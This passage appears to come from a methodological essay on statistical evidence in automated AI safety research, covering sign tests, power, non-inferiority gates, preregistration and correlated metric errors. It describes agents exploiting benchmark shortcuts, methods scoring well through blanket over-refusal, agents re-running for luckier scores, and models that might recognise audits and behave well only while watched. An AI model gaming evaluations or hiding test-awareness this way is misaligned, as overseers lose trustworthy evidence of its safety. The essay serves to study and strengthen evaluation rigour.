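If the claim is only about the three models tested, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to 2.0 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed in this way, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and don't try to generalize to a population of models. This is appropriate when a developer is testing a fix for its own model, but not when researchers claim that their method works across models.

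The spread between models can be large. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of several language models on more than 20,000 questions each. Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.9 points on a Mistral model. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model it lowered accuracy by 39.5 points, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran it. Testing the first two models on more questions would not have revealed this.

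### When every held-out pair improves

The sign test is the simplest way to judge a method's consistency. It counts how many held-out cases improve (a case could be one model or, for weak-to-strong supervision, a pair of models). If the method does nothing, each case is as likely to get worse as to get better, so the chance that all m cases improve is (1/2)^m. The last column of the table gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all such cases that the method improves.

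| Pairs tested, all improved | One-sided p-value | Share of pairs improved, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 37% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 47% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 55% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 74% |

With three or four pairs, the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level even if the method succeeds on every pair. With ten, the result is significant if the method fails on one pair (p ≈ 0.01), but not quite if it fails on two (p ≈ 0.055).

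The last column matters more for safety. A method that fails on a quarter of model pairs could still succeed on ten out of ten. To be 95% confident that it works on at least 90% of pairs, a team would need 29 successes in a row. All these figures assume that the pairs are independent and drawn at random from the population of interest, but researchers tend to pick models that are open, small and convenient.

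A t-test also uses the size of each improvement, so it can reach significance with only four pairs. However, it has little power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Take the same spread as before and 200 prompts per pair. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 50²/200) = 10.6 points. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest average effect that researchers would detect 80% of the time is

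- 1.65 × 10.6 = 17.5 points with four pairs
- 0.85 × 10.6 = 9.0 points with ten pairs

The multipliers come from the noncentral t distribution. Using 10,000 prompts per pair would lower the two figures only to 16.5 and 8.5 points. If the true effect varied by 20 points between pairs instead of 10, the original figures would rise to 33.5 and 17.3. In the original example, a true average effect of 12 points would fail to reach significance about half the time with four pairs, so a null result from four pairs is weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

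### Ten failures on five models

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covers ten alignment failures but only five target models. Qwen3.5-2B was the target for sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking. Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Olmo-3-7B were each the target for two failures, and Gemma-2-2B was the target only for deception.

The top methods won in all ten cases on the hidden benchmarks, which would give a sign-test p-value of 1/1,024 if the cases were independent. Counting each target model once gives 1/32. Either way, the wins are decent evidence that the agents' search tends to find methods that carry over to a new benchmark.

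It is much weaker evidence about any one method. Each failure had its own winning method, which the researchers tested on only one larger model, so the sign test for that method gives a p-value of 1/2. The ten tests on larger models also used only five different models, and four of the tests used Phi-4 14B.

The number of test items limits what each benchmark can show about a single model. If training changes the result on a fraction d of n items, the smallest change that a one-sided 5% test will detect 80% of the time is about

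2.49 × √(d / n)

When d is 30%, that is 9.6 points for the study's rough average of 200 items and 27 points for its minimum of 25. Benchmarks of this size are large enough to detect large safety gains but can easily miss a moderate loss of ability.

### What the capability gate misses

The study's capability gate allowed drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed it, although all ten scored lower on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and five lost at least 9.5 points.

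The gate compares two separate 95% intervals, which wastes information because both models answered the same questions. Kübler and colleagues instead recommend a one-sided McNemar test, which uses only the questions on which the two models' results differ and, like the REUSE method, compares the wins and losses with coin flips. They calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, with accuracy near 50% and a tenth of the results changing.

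A 10-point drop on the gate's 200 IFEval prompts is a net loss of 20 prompts. If 60 results changed, the model lost 40 prompts and gained 20, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. Even if 100 results changed, the model lost 60 and gained 40, which would happen by chance 2.8% of the time. A paired test would therefore probably have flagged all five of the larger drops.

Even a paired test can miss smaller drops, but pooling the cases helps to find them. Suppose that each of ten methods loses 25 prompts and gains 15, a drop of 5 points. The p-value for each method is about 0.08, so none of the drops is significant at the 5% level. Together, the methods lose 250 prompts and gain 150. If the ten cases are independent, this net loss of 100 is 5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million.

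The real scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, show a similar pattern. Five of the ten methods lost at least 9.5 points and the other five lost at least half a point, the smallest possible change on 200 prompts, so the average drop was at least 5 points. The other two capability tests show no such pattern. MMLU scores were flat or higher for eight of the ten methods, and GSM8K scores for seven, although the reward-hacking method lost 10 points on GSM8K.

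However, the ten cases are not independent. The three methods for Qwen3.5-2B share a target model, so if the untrained model's measured score was too high by chance, all three would appear to have caused a drop. In the worst case, methods that share a target have perfectly correlated errors, and the ten cases count as only about 4.5 independent ones. The pooled result in the invented example would then be 3.4 standard errors from zero instead of 5, which is still convincing. But all ten methods were also tested on the same 200 prompts, and any quirk those prompts share would weaken the evidence further.

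For the real scores, counting each model once gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 3%. But IFEval was one of three capability tests and stood out only in hindsight, and correcting for this raises the p-value to about 9%. The direction of the changes is therefore only suggestive. Their size is stronger evidence, because four of the five target models had at least one drop of 9.5 points or more. An exact test would need the result for every prompt, so that researchers could resample prompts and models together.

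### No significant harm and non-inferiority

When a gate rejects a method only for statistically significant harm, a small test is easier to pass than a large one. At 70% accuracy, a version of the gate with 25 questions per benchmark would allow drops of about 35 points.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that a method causes an unacceptable loss, rather than the usual assumption that it causes none. Before testing, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The method passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. A method tested on too few questions fails because the interval is too wide.

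Suppose the margin is 5 points and training changes the result on 20% of 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then 3.2 points, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 5.2 points above the measured loss. The trained model would therefore pass only if it scored slightly higher than the untrained one. None of the ten reported methods scored higher on IFEval, so all ten would have failed.

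Such a test would also reject about half of the methods that do no harm at all, because 200 prompts are too few for a 5-point margin. To pass a harmless method 80% of the time, the number of items has to be about

n = 6.18 × d / Δ²

where d is again the fraction of items whose result changes and Δ is the margin. With d at 20%, a 5-point margin needs about 500 items and a 3-point margin about 1,400. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) arrives at 2,730 items for a 2-point margin in an example where 17.7% of results changed. That was nearly three times as many as the evaluation had used, even though the two models' overall scores differed by only 0.58 points.

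A statistically significant loss can also be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models on a set of puzzles in English and Korean and found significant differences between the two languages for four of the models. None exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin, so the paper calls the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is tolerable, and any method will pass if the margin is wide enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this by reporting the tightest margin that its data support. In the example with 200 prompts, a measured loss of 10 points would show only that the true loss was below about 15, and readers could decide whether that was acceptable.

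The wording of a claim should reflect the kind of test behind it. The paper by Chen and colleagues describes optimizing safety "while preserving general capability", whereas their web version reads "while largely preserving general capability". The gate alone supports neither wording, but the second is closer to the measured scores.

### Adding models, attacks or items

More items help most when the claim is about one model, as with a capability check before release. For a claim about models in general, extra items soon add little. In the example with τ = 10 and σ = 50, the two sources of variance are equal at 25 prompts per model, and beyond that the differences between models contribute more. Psychologists also choose between more participants and more trials per participant, and *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* finds that adding participants gives the greatest power.

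A new model costs more than a new prompt, because researchers have to train it before they can test it. If one more model costs as much as C more prompts, the most efficient number of prompts per model is (σ / τ) × √C. With σ / τ = 5 and C = 400, that is 5 × 20 = 100. A team that already has 200 prompts per model should therefore spend any extra money on models.

Attack families need their own replication. If a defence's effect also varies between attack families, with standard deviation τ_A, then testing a families on each of m models gives a variance of roughly

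τ² / m + τ_A² / a + σ² / (man)

Suppose τ_A is also 10 points and the team can run 2,000 tests. The standard error is 10.5 points with ten models and one attack family, and 7.2 points with four models and four families. The formula leaves out interactions between particular models and attacks, which would increase both standard errors. Chen and colleagues used one hidden benchmark per failure, so testing more models on it would reveal little about other attacks. For jailbreaks and prompt injection in particular, a second and third hidden attack family would probably be more useful than another model.

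If every model gets the same prompts, any peculiarity of those prompts affects all the models, so adding models cannot average it out. Giving each model a different random sample from a large pool of prompts solves this. The trained and untrained versions of each model should still answer the same prompts, because the comparison between them is the one that matters.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. Asking each question several times also helps if a model's answers vary between attempts. In an example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated answers reduce only the error caused by this variation, so they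 can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

Test items that share a source need clustered standard errors, which account for correlated results within a group. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large. Jailbreak prompts have the same structure when researchers apply several attacks to the same harmful request. If 40 requests appear in five versions each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

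Some safety researchers already analyse their data this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. For one of its measurements, counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Clustering by model is harder, because the usual formula for clustered errors is unreliable with only a handful of clusters. With five models, it is safer to calculate the average effect for each and run a t-test on the five averages. The resulting interval will often be wide, because five models provide only limited evidence about other models.

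## A final evaluation fixed in advance and used once

Whether a method passes an evaluation can depend on which statistical test researchers apply to its scores. All ten methods in the August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner passed the study's capability gate, but all ten would have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin on instruction-following. Researchers who choose the test after seeing the scores can choose the one that gives the result they hoped for, even if the research agent never had access to the data.

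*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2023) defines preregistration as declaring an analysis plan before carrying out the analysis. Researchers usually file the plan with a service that time-stamps it, so readers can compare it with the finished paper. A hidden test limits what the agent can learn about the data, while preregistration limits what the researchers can do with the result, because they fix the method, data, analysis and threshold for success before anyone sees a score.

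The choice of how to measure success can greatly change a result. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. A model was right almost 100% of the time about whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, largely because so few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, it explained only about 35% of the variation. A safety team can similarly choose whether to count refusals or grade how harmful the answers are, and whether to average over models or count how many improved.

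### A protocol for a method found by agents

For a method that came out of an automated search, the steps could be:

1. **Freeze the method.** The team stores the training code, settings, data-generation scripts and random seeds, and publishes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. The training procedure is what matters here, since the evaluator will apply it to new models.
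2. **Name the held-out models, attack families and tasks, or the rule for drawing them.** The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to draw the same set.
3. **State one primary measure, a threshold for success, limits on harm and the sample size.** The plan can list other analyses, but none of them can rescue a method that fails on the primary measure.
4. **Say what will happen if something breaks.** The plan should cover crashes, unusable outputs and models that become unavailable.
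5. **Rehearse on development data.** The team runs the whole pipeline, including the final analysis, and then locks it.
6. **Have a party outside the search run the test once.** In *Automating ML for Science*, one separate agent scores the submitted models on the test set and another inspects the search for cheating.
7. **Publish the result, whatever it is,** along with the plan and a list of every departure from it.

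Software can enforce some of this. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that run experiments, the final run could not start unless 167 files matched their locked hashes. The researchers also committed to the test's random seed in advance by publishing a salted hash of it. The salt, a string of extra random characters, stops anyone from recovering the seed by hashing every likely number.

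### A specimen registration

This invented example registers the final test of a jailbreak defence:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The method makes small open chat models refuse more jailbreaks from three attack families that the search did not use |
| Method | Training code and settings with the published hash; one training run per model, seed 11 |
| Models | Ten, drawn at random from open chat models of 2 to 10 billion parameters, one per developer, excluding developers whose models the search used; two spares |
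| Prompts | 210 harmful requests per model, different for each model, with 70 each in cipher, in a rare language, and spread over several turns |
| Primary measure | Rise in refusal rate from the untrained to the trained model, averaged over the ten models |
| Success | The lower end of a one-sided 95% interval, from a t-test on the ten models' results, is above 10 points |
| Harm limits | On 500 instruction-following prompts and 500 harmless requests, the upper end of the same kind of interval for the average loss is below 5 points, and no single model loses more than 15 |
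| Breakdowns | If a run stops before producing a score, one rerun with the same code and seed; after a second stop, the first spare model |
| Evaluator | An outside team, which runs the test once and publishes the result within a month |

If the rises vary between models with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, as in the earlier sample-size example, the measured average rise must exceed 16.1 points for the method to succeed. A method with a true average rise of 19 points would succeed about 80% of the time.

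The 5-point harm limits apply to averages because a separate test on each model would be too strict. If a harmless method had an 80% chance of passing on each model, it would pass on all ten only about 11% of the time. The 15-point limit is meant to catch severe damage to one model that an average could hide.

### Frozen descriptions in the August 2026 study

The nearest existing practice in automated safety research comes from the study by Chen and colleagues, in which each agent wrote a description of its method before training a model. This "mini-paper" gave the method's motivation, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings, but no results. The system froze the text and reused it word for word when it posted the score. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and a second compared the code with the mini-paper. The second monitor rejected the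 method if the two differed materially or if the text left out a detail needed to reproduce the run.

Freezing the descriptions stops an agent from inventing a rationale after seeing the score, or from describing a different method from the one it ran. But it doesn't commit the agent to a result. In the sample mini-paper that Chen and colleagues print, the agent expects its training to transfer to unseen questions, but doesn't say by how much or what would count as failure. Freezing the descriptions also doesn't prevent the winner's curse, because a search with 150 frozen descriptions still reports the best of 150 scores. An agent can also re-run an unchanged model to get a luckier score while its description stays accurate.

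The researchers made no similar commitment for the final test of the winning method. The Petri audits tested ten failures at three conversation lengths, so the researchers could have registered in advance how many of the 30 combinations had to improve, by how much, and whether one worse result would count as a failure. This would have taken almost no extra work, since they were already choosing the method without using the audits.

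### Evidence from earlier uses

Machine-learning competitions have long used sealed test sets. The organisers also fix the metric and score everyone in the same way, so entrants have little freedom in how to analyse the results. This has worked fairly well, judging by the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues compared, but Baidu's use of extra accounts shows that organisers also need to enforce the rules on access to the test set.

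Registered reports deal with a different problem, which is that failed results often go unpublished. Reviewers judge the research question and plan, and the authors run the experiments only after approval. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted workshops on this format in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues consider it harder to implement than ordinary preregistration because it requires teams of qualified reviewers. The need for reviewers would be a particular obstacle for searches that finish in two days.

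Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part preregistration form for predictive modelling. Researchers fill in the first part before training, to fix the question, outcome, data and metrics. They fill in the second before testing, to record the final model and whether they have already looked at the test data. Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered one.

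But when the researchers asked what the students would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. The trial had no comparison group and was too small to show how much the form helps, though it suggests that filling in a form is not enough to make people treat a test as final.

Preregistration has also begun to spread to experiments with AI agents. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls on conferences, journals and funders to make it standard practice. The closest case to an automated safety search comes from finance. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models search for stock-trading strategies, with about 100 candidates in a typical run. Gençay froze the protocol before the main runs and mainly measured how the chosen strategy performed in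 later years that the search had not used.

Sixteen ordinary searches each reported a winning strategy. Another 37 searches used a threshold adjusted for the number of strategies already tried, and 36 of these reported no discovery. In every group, the 95% interval for the chosen strategy's later performance included zero. The intervals were wide, so some strategies may have had a real advantage, but the registered test gave no good evidence that any of the 16 reported winners did.

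Registering a prediction can also show that the researchers were wrong. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reports that, after the first study, the researchers expected Codex's solution not to transfer to new recordings. They registered their hypotheses before the second study, in which the core of Codex's algorithm transferred best.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used held-out models to study how often AI agents damage business databases. Khurdi developed the test on four models, named three others for the final run and chose a replacement in advance. One favoured finding was that models sometimes say they are refusing a forbidden change but make it anyway. The plan required this to be the most common kind of damage in at least one large held-out model. It occurred once in one of the two large held-out models and never in the other, so Khurdi demoted the finding.

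The same study shows how a plan can fall short. Its plan required a "pooled" rate above 0.5 without saying how to pool the results. Khurdi reported the results of two readings, 0.575 and 0.494. Writing the primary measure as a formula would have avoided this ambiguity. The plan also required a rerun whenever more than 20% of the runs for a model and task ended in errors, but Khurdi kept two such sets of results, with error rates of 56% and 38%, and disclosed this.

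Someone also has to compare the results with the plan. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, registered a series of studies run entirely by AI agents. In one study, the agent had written a rule that it would qualify its main claim if control tests produced similar effects. The control tests did produce similar effects, but the agent's draft did not apply the rule. A second AI, reviewing the draft with access to the records, caught the omission, and the agent withdrew the claim. Fujimura also changed the plan for the series after seeing three results, by counting a pilot run and dropping the last planned run, and reported this as a deviation.

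### Costs, crashes and failed methods

Expensive data are still useful after a single test, because they can serve as development data for the next search. One test can also cover several methods if the plan names them all, since naming a few instead of one barely widens the margin of error. A team needs a final test only for claims that people will rely on, since it can track everyday progress on other data.

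Whether a failed run can be repeated should depend on whether anyone has seen its score. If a run crashes before producing a score, nobody has learned anything from it, so a rerun with the same code and seed does no harm. A bug found after the score is more of a problem, because people tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Khurdi's plan therefore stated that if the test software was fixed after a held-out model had run, that model would no longer count as held out, and the test would restart on a fresh model. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) reports a similar rule, under which the researchers never repeated a run that had given a valid verdict.

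Researchers sometimes find that they ran the wrong test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the main run used a different agent and outcome measure from the registered ones. The researchers disclosed this, reported the run as a null result and then ran the registered experiment. This remedy is reasonable as long as both results stay in the paper.

A team whose method fails will usually want to revise it and try again. It should be free to do so, under these rules:

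- The team publishes the failure before it starts the revision.
- The revised method counts as a new method, with its own registration.
- The new test uses a new final set, and the old set becomes development data.
- The new registration lists every earlier attempt.

The last rule matters because new data alone do not prevent lucky passes. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing each test, a team that makes ten independent attempts, each on a fresh set, has about a 40% chance of at least one pass.

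### Refreshed sets and a shared error allowance

Sealed sets also become less useful over time, because their prompts can leak into training data and newer models may already refuse everything in them. Researchers can deal with this by registering a rule for drawing new material instead of a permanent list. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after the registration, since nobody can have tuned a method to a model that did not yet exist. For the releases they studied, from four companies, the median wait was 10.3 days. A safety team would have to limit the eligible models to those it can train.

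They tested the idea on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, a model read food diaries from two days and judged which day was lower in calories. The second day was lower about half the time, and a combination of prompt and settings counted as producing a false effect if the model chose that day at least 53% of the time. Of 44 combinations that did so, only 12 (27%) did so again on the next model. By a count of their published results, 44 of all 184 usable combinations (24%) reached the threshold, so choosing one that had worked before gave almost no advantage on the next model. However, each result rested on at most 100 items, so many of the original effects were probably due to chance, and testing on new items might have shown this just as well as testing on a new model.

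If new sets are too expensive, a team can divide a fixed error allowance among several uses of one set. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing a method whose true average rise is 10 points or less, and plans up to five attempts. It can allow a 1% chance of error on each attempt. In the specimen registration, the measured average rise would then have to exceed 19.4 points instead of 16.1.

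This works on a reused set only if the team stops at its first pass and learns nothing from a failed test except that the method failed. Each attempt then has only one possible history, such as three failures before the fourth, so the five methods are equivalent to a list fixed in advance, as in the counting argument for one-bit replies. If the evaluator also revealed the scores, or even which limits the method broke, many histories would be possible and the guarantee would no longer hold. The evaluator should therefore announce each failure immediately but withhold the details until the set is retired. With a fresh set for each attempt, it can publish everything immediately, although the attempts still have to share the 5%.

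Alpha-investing is a more flexible scheme in which each success adds to the allowance for further tests. Gençay tried a stopping rule modelled on it but claims no statistical guarantee, because the strategies in a search depend too much on one another. For a handful of final tests, equal shares are easier to register and check.

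## Why held-out scores cannot reveal a metric that measures the wrong thing

Registering a final test in advance stops researchers from picking a convenient measure after seeing the scores, but the registered measure may still be wrong. Suppose the specimen registration for a jailbreak defence had set no limits on harm. A method that made models refuse every request would then have passed on ten new models and three new attack families, and other teams could have reproduced the result.

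### The argument

1. A held-out set changes the cases (the prompts, attacks, tasks or models) but keeps the measure.
2. The measure can rise for some reason other than greater safety, and that reason can be present in both sets.
3. A method that exploits it will score well on both.
4. A small held-out gap therefore shows that the score carries over to new cases, but not that safety does.

The formal version takes two lines. Ignoring luck, write each score as the method's true safety plus an error that is the same on both sets:

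D = s_D + e

H = s_H + e

Subtracting the held-out score H from the development score D gives D − H = s_D − s_H, the difference in true safety. The metric's error is the same in both scores, so it cancels. If true safety is 0.30 on the development set and 0.28 on the held-out set, and the error adds 0.50 to each, the scores are 0.80 and 0.78. The gap of 0.02 would be the same if the error were zero.

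The argument assumes that the metric's error is the same on the development and held-out sets. If the error were 0.50 on the development set but only 0.10 on the held-out set, the gap between the two scores would widen by 0.40 and the problem would be obvious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studies models trained on a language model's grades, finds that a trick tied to one particular answer works only on the training set, while a trick tied to a form of answer also works on new questions. Held-out questions can therefore expose a memorised answer, but not a style of answer that the judge overrates everywhere.

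Searching over many methods makes the shared error worse. Suppose true safety, shared error and luck each vary independently between methods with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring of 150 methods will lead the average by about 23 points, with a third of the lead coming from each source. Rescoring that method on fresh items removes the luck and leaves a lead of about 15 points, half of which is still shared error.

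*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, argues that a benchmark can give consistent scores while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

### Shortcuts that survive a shifted test

Wen and colleagues tried to keep shortcuts out of their mathematics and coding data, in which a model has to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. They balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of coding difficulty, so that a model could not guess from difficulty alone. They also collected coding solutions from various language models to avoid the quirks of any one model. For the shifted tests, they used problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and coding problems harder than those in the training data.

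The agents found shortcuts anyway. In mathematics they relied on the most frequent answer, and in coding they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Methods built on such patterns also passed the shifted tests.

A likely reason is that the shift changed the problems but not how models solve them. Language models that solve a problem correctly all reach the same answer, while their mistakes tend to differ, and this can be true of competition problems as well as easier ones. Similarly, a model that writes better code than other models on easy problems will often do so on hard ones.

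These methods labeled solutions correctly, but a high PGR does not by itself show success at weak-to-strong supervision. In practice there may be no rival solutions to compare, and a method that depends on comparing them would then fail, however well it had done on AIME.

A more revealing test would give the method only one solution per problem, so that it could not pick out the most frequent answer. But researchers would need to suspect this shortcut before they could design the test. Wen and colleagues instead ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit. They also recommend using several domains in future searches, which would help if at least one domain lacked the pattern that a method exploits.

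### Refusing harmless requests

In the HarmBench search by Chen and colleagues, the methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, against 28.6% for those that passed, and the StrongREJECT search showed a similar difference. These are development scores, but a simple model shows why the advantage would carry over to held-out prompts. Suppose training makes a model refuse a random fraction q of all requests, whatever they ask for, and leaves it otherwise unchanged. If it used to refuse a share b of harmful prompts, it now refuses b + q(1 − b). The headroom closed is

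q(1 − b) / (1 − b) = q

The result does not depend on b, so every jailbreak benchmark would show the same improvement. The held-out gap would be zero, even though the model had become no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The winners that passed the check gained almost nothing on benchmarks not used in their search. A held-out jailbreak benchmark alone would therefore probably have favoured the methods that refused too much.

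The over-refusal check limits this error but doesn't remove it. If an untrained model complied with 80% of harmless requests, it could start refusing 27.5% of all requests at random and still meet the 58% minimum, because 0.80 × 0.725 = 0.58. These refusals would close 27.5% of the headroom, nearly as much as the 28.6% closed by the accepted HarmBench methods. This doesn't show that those methods worked by refusing more, but it is a reason to report the compliance rate next to the safety score instead of only a pass or fail.

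Measuring more kinds of safety does not help if refusing improves all of them. When agents trained GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, against ten safety dimensions at once, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the check for over-refusal. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. The failed submission did better on nine of the ten dimensions, closing 57.8% of the headroom on self-harm against 13.3%, and 88.3% on harassment or hate against 32.5%. Its average over-refusal rating was 1.87 against 1.05, on a scale from 1 to 10. Of the 73 submissions in that search that failed any check, 69 failed the over-refusal check.

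Before a search, researchers can look for faults like this by scoring a deliberately useless method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) did so for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A method that answered "unsafe" every time scored higher than five of the models tested. This method would score about the same on a held-out half of R-Judge with the same mix of safe and unsafe records, so splitting the data would not have revealed the problem.

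### Changing the measure as well as the cases

Researchers can test the winning method with a different metric, and a disagreement between the two results may expose a fault in the original metric. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard tests for measures of something that researchers cannot observe directly. Measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different things should not correlate strongly (discriminant validity). A jailbreak benchmark fails the second test if its score rises just as much when a model becomes unhelpful as when it becomes safer.

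How much a second measure can reveal depends on what it shares with the original. Let c be an error common to both measures, and let u₁ and u₂ be errors specific to each:

M₁ = s + c + u₁

M₂ = s + c + u₂

The difference between the two scores is u₁ − u₂, so adding a second measure can expose an error specific to one of them. It cannot expose an error common to both, because that error cancels out, just as it does between scores on a development set and a held-out set.

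Over-refusal is easy to detect because it raises the jailbreak score while lowering compliance with harmless requests. Babble is another fault that a simple check can catch. A model that produces it looks safe to an AI judge because nothing it writes is harmful, so in the ten-dimension searches Chen and colleagues counted a response as degenerate if it had fewer than three words or if fewer than 40% of its words were distinct. This rule doesn't rely on a judge, so it can't share a judge's mistakes.

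An audit in a different format can also work, as when Petri exposed the lowest-ranked deception method as less safe than no training.

The over-refusal check in the ten-dimension searches was less independent because the same Petri judge rated both safety and over-refusal in the same conversations. If this judge rated polite but useless answers as helpful, a method that produced such answers would look safe and also pass the check. The conversations were also adversarial, so they probably contained few ordinary harmless requests. The check could therefore miss a model that had become reluctant to help with everyday questions.

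Using several judges from different developers helps less than one might expect because their mistakes overlap. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) asked three language models to judge incorrect programs without a reference answer. The models accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the programs. If their mistakes were independent, requiring a unanimous vote would let through 6.9% of the incorrect programs, but it let through 16.4%.

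The problem was much larger when a model had been trained against a judge. A panel of judges from three model families then unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong answers, averaged over three training runs. This figure is more relevant to an automated search, because an agent that tries to raise a judge's score is likely to find the mistakes that judges share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* likewise found that combining judges into a jury preserved any doubt they shared, and that the trained model turned this doubt into a refusal.

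Agreement between two benchmarks can mislead for the same reason. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.72, adjusted for general ability, between jailbreak safety and scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. The paper treats this as only conditional evidence that both measure safety, partly because the two tests overlap in content.

### When the audit becomes the target

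A measure can also lose its independence when agents start optimising for it. This happened to Petri when Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8. The trial resembles a likely future use of automated safety research, in which a current model helps align a more capable successor. The checkpoint scored 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, and Sonnet 5 scored 156.

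The checkpoint had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data for it but not change the training method. The search took about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap with only about 2,400 examples, while the released model closed 72%.

Petri supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so it was no longer the separate check on the result that it had been in the main searches. Running the audit again with new scenarios would show whether the 65% was due to luck, but not whether the judge overrates something the training data taught the model to do.

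For the same reason, the comparison with the released model is less favourable than it looks. Sonnet 5 worked specifically to raise this score, whereas Anthropic presumably had wider aims in its full training. Two models with similar Petri scores could differ considerably in ways that Petri does not measure.

Chen and colleagues added checks for over-refusal and for awareness of being tested, the latter because they were concerned that a model might recognise an audit and behave well only while it lasted. In the ten-dimension searches on open models, the judge rated this awareness from 1, for no sign of it, to 10, for a model that says unprompted that it is being tested and explains how it knows. A model that recognised the audit but didn't mention it would get a 1, and could also get a good safety rating, because both ratings depend on what the model writes. A test based on the model's internal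 activations might not share this weakness.

The trial is still some evidence of improvement. In the main searches, methods developed on benchmarks usually improved Petri scores too, which suggests that Petri measures something real. But no agent had tuned those methods to Petri, and the connection could weaken once an agent does.

An independent test of the trained checkpoint could use scenarios written and graded by people. It could also use the public benchmarks from the main experiments, although Chen and colleagues note that new benchmarks need to be chosen as models become more capable. They did not examine whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

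### Correlated errors in safety evidence

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* extends the problem from single metrics to whole bodies of safety research. It considers how developers reach an overall judgement about whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They can't safely settle this by giving the system a chance to cause serious harm and watching what it does. They have to rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests and probes of the system's internals, and then judge how much these reveal about its real aims.

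The paper argues that people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. If agents later design their own safety metrics, a hidden flaw in one metric will spread to all the research that optimises for it.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. The paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% before the studies, and that each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

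Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. The same ten results then leave about a one in 11 chance that the system is scheming. A hundred more studies based on the same theory would barely change that chance. Held-out data in each study would not help either, because the held-out results would depend on the same theory.

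Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids the most dangerous case. According to their paper, they use "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead of open-ended human judgement to determine whether a fix works. In the web version, they make the stronger claim that the decision rests with "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

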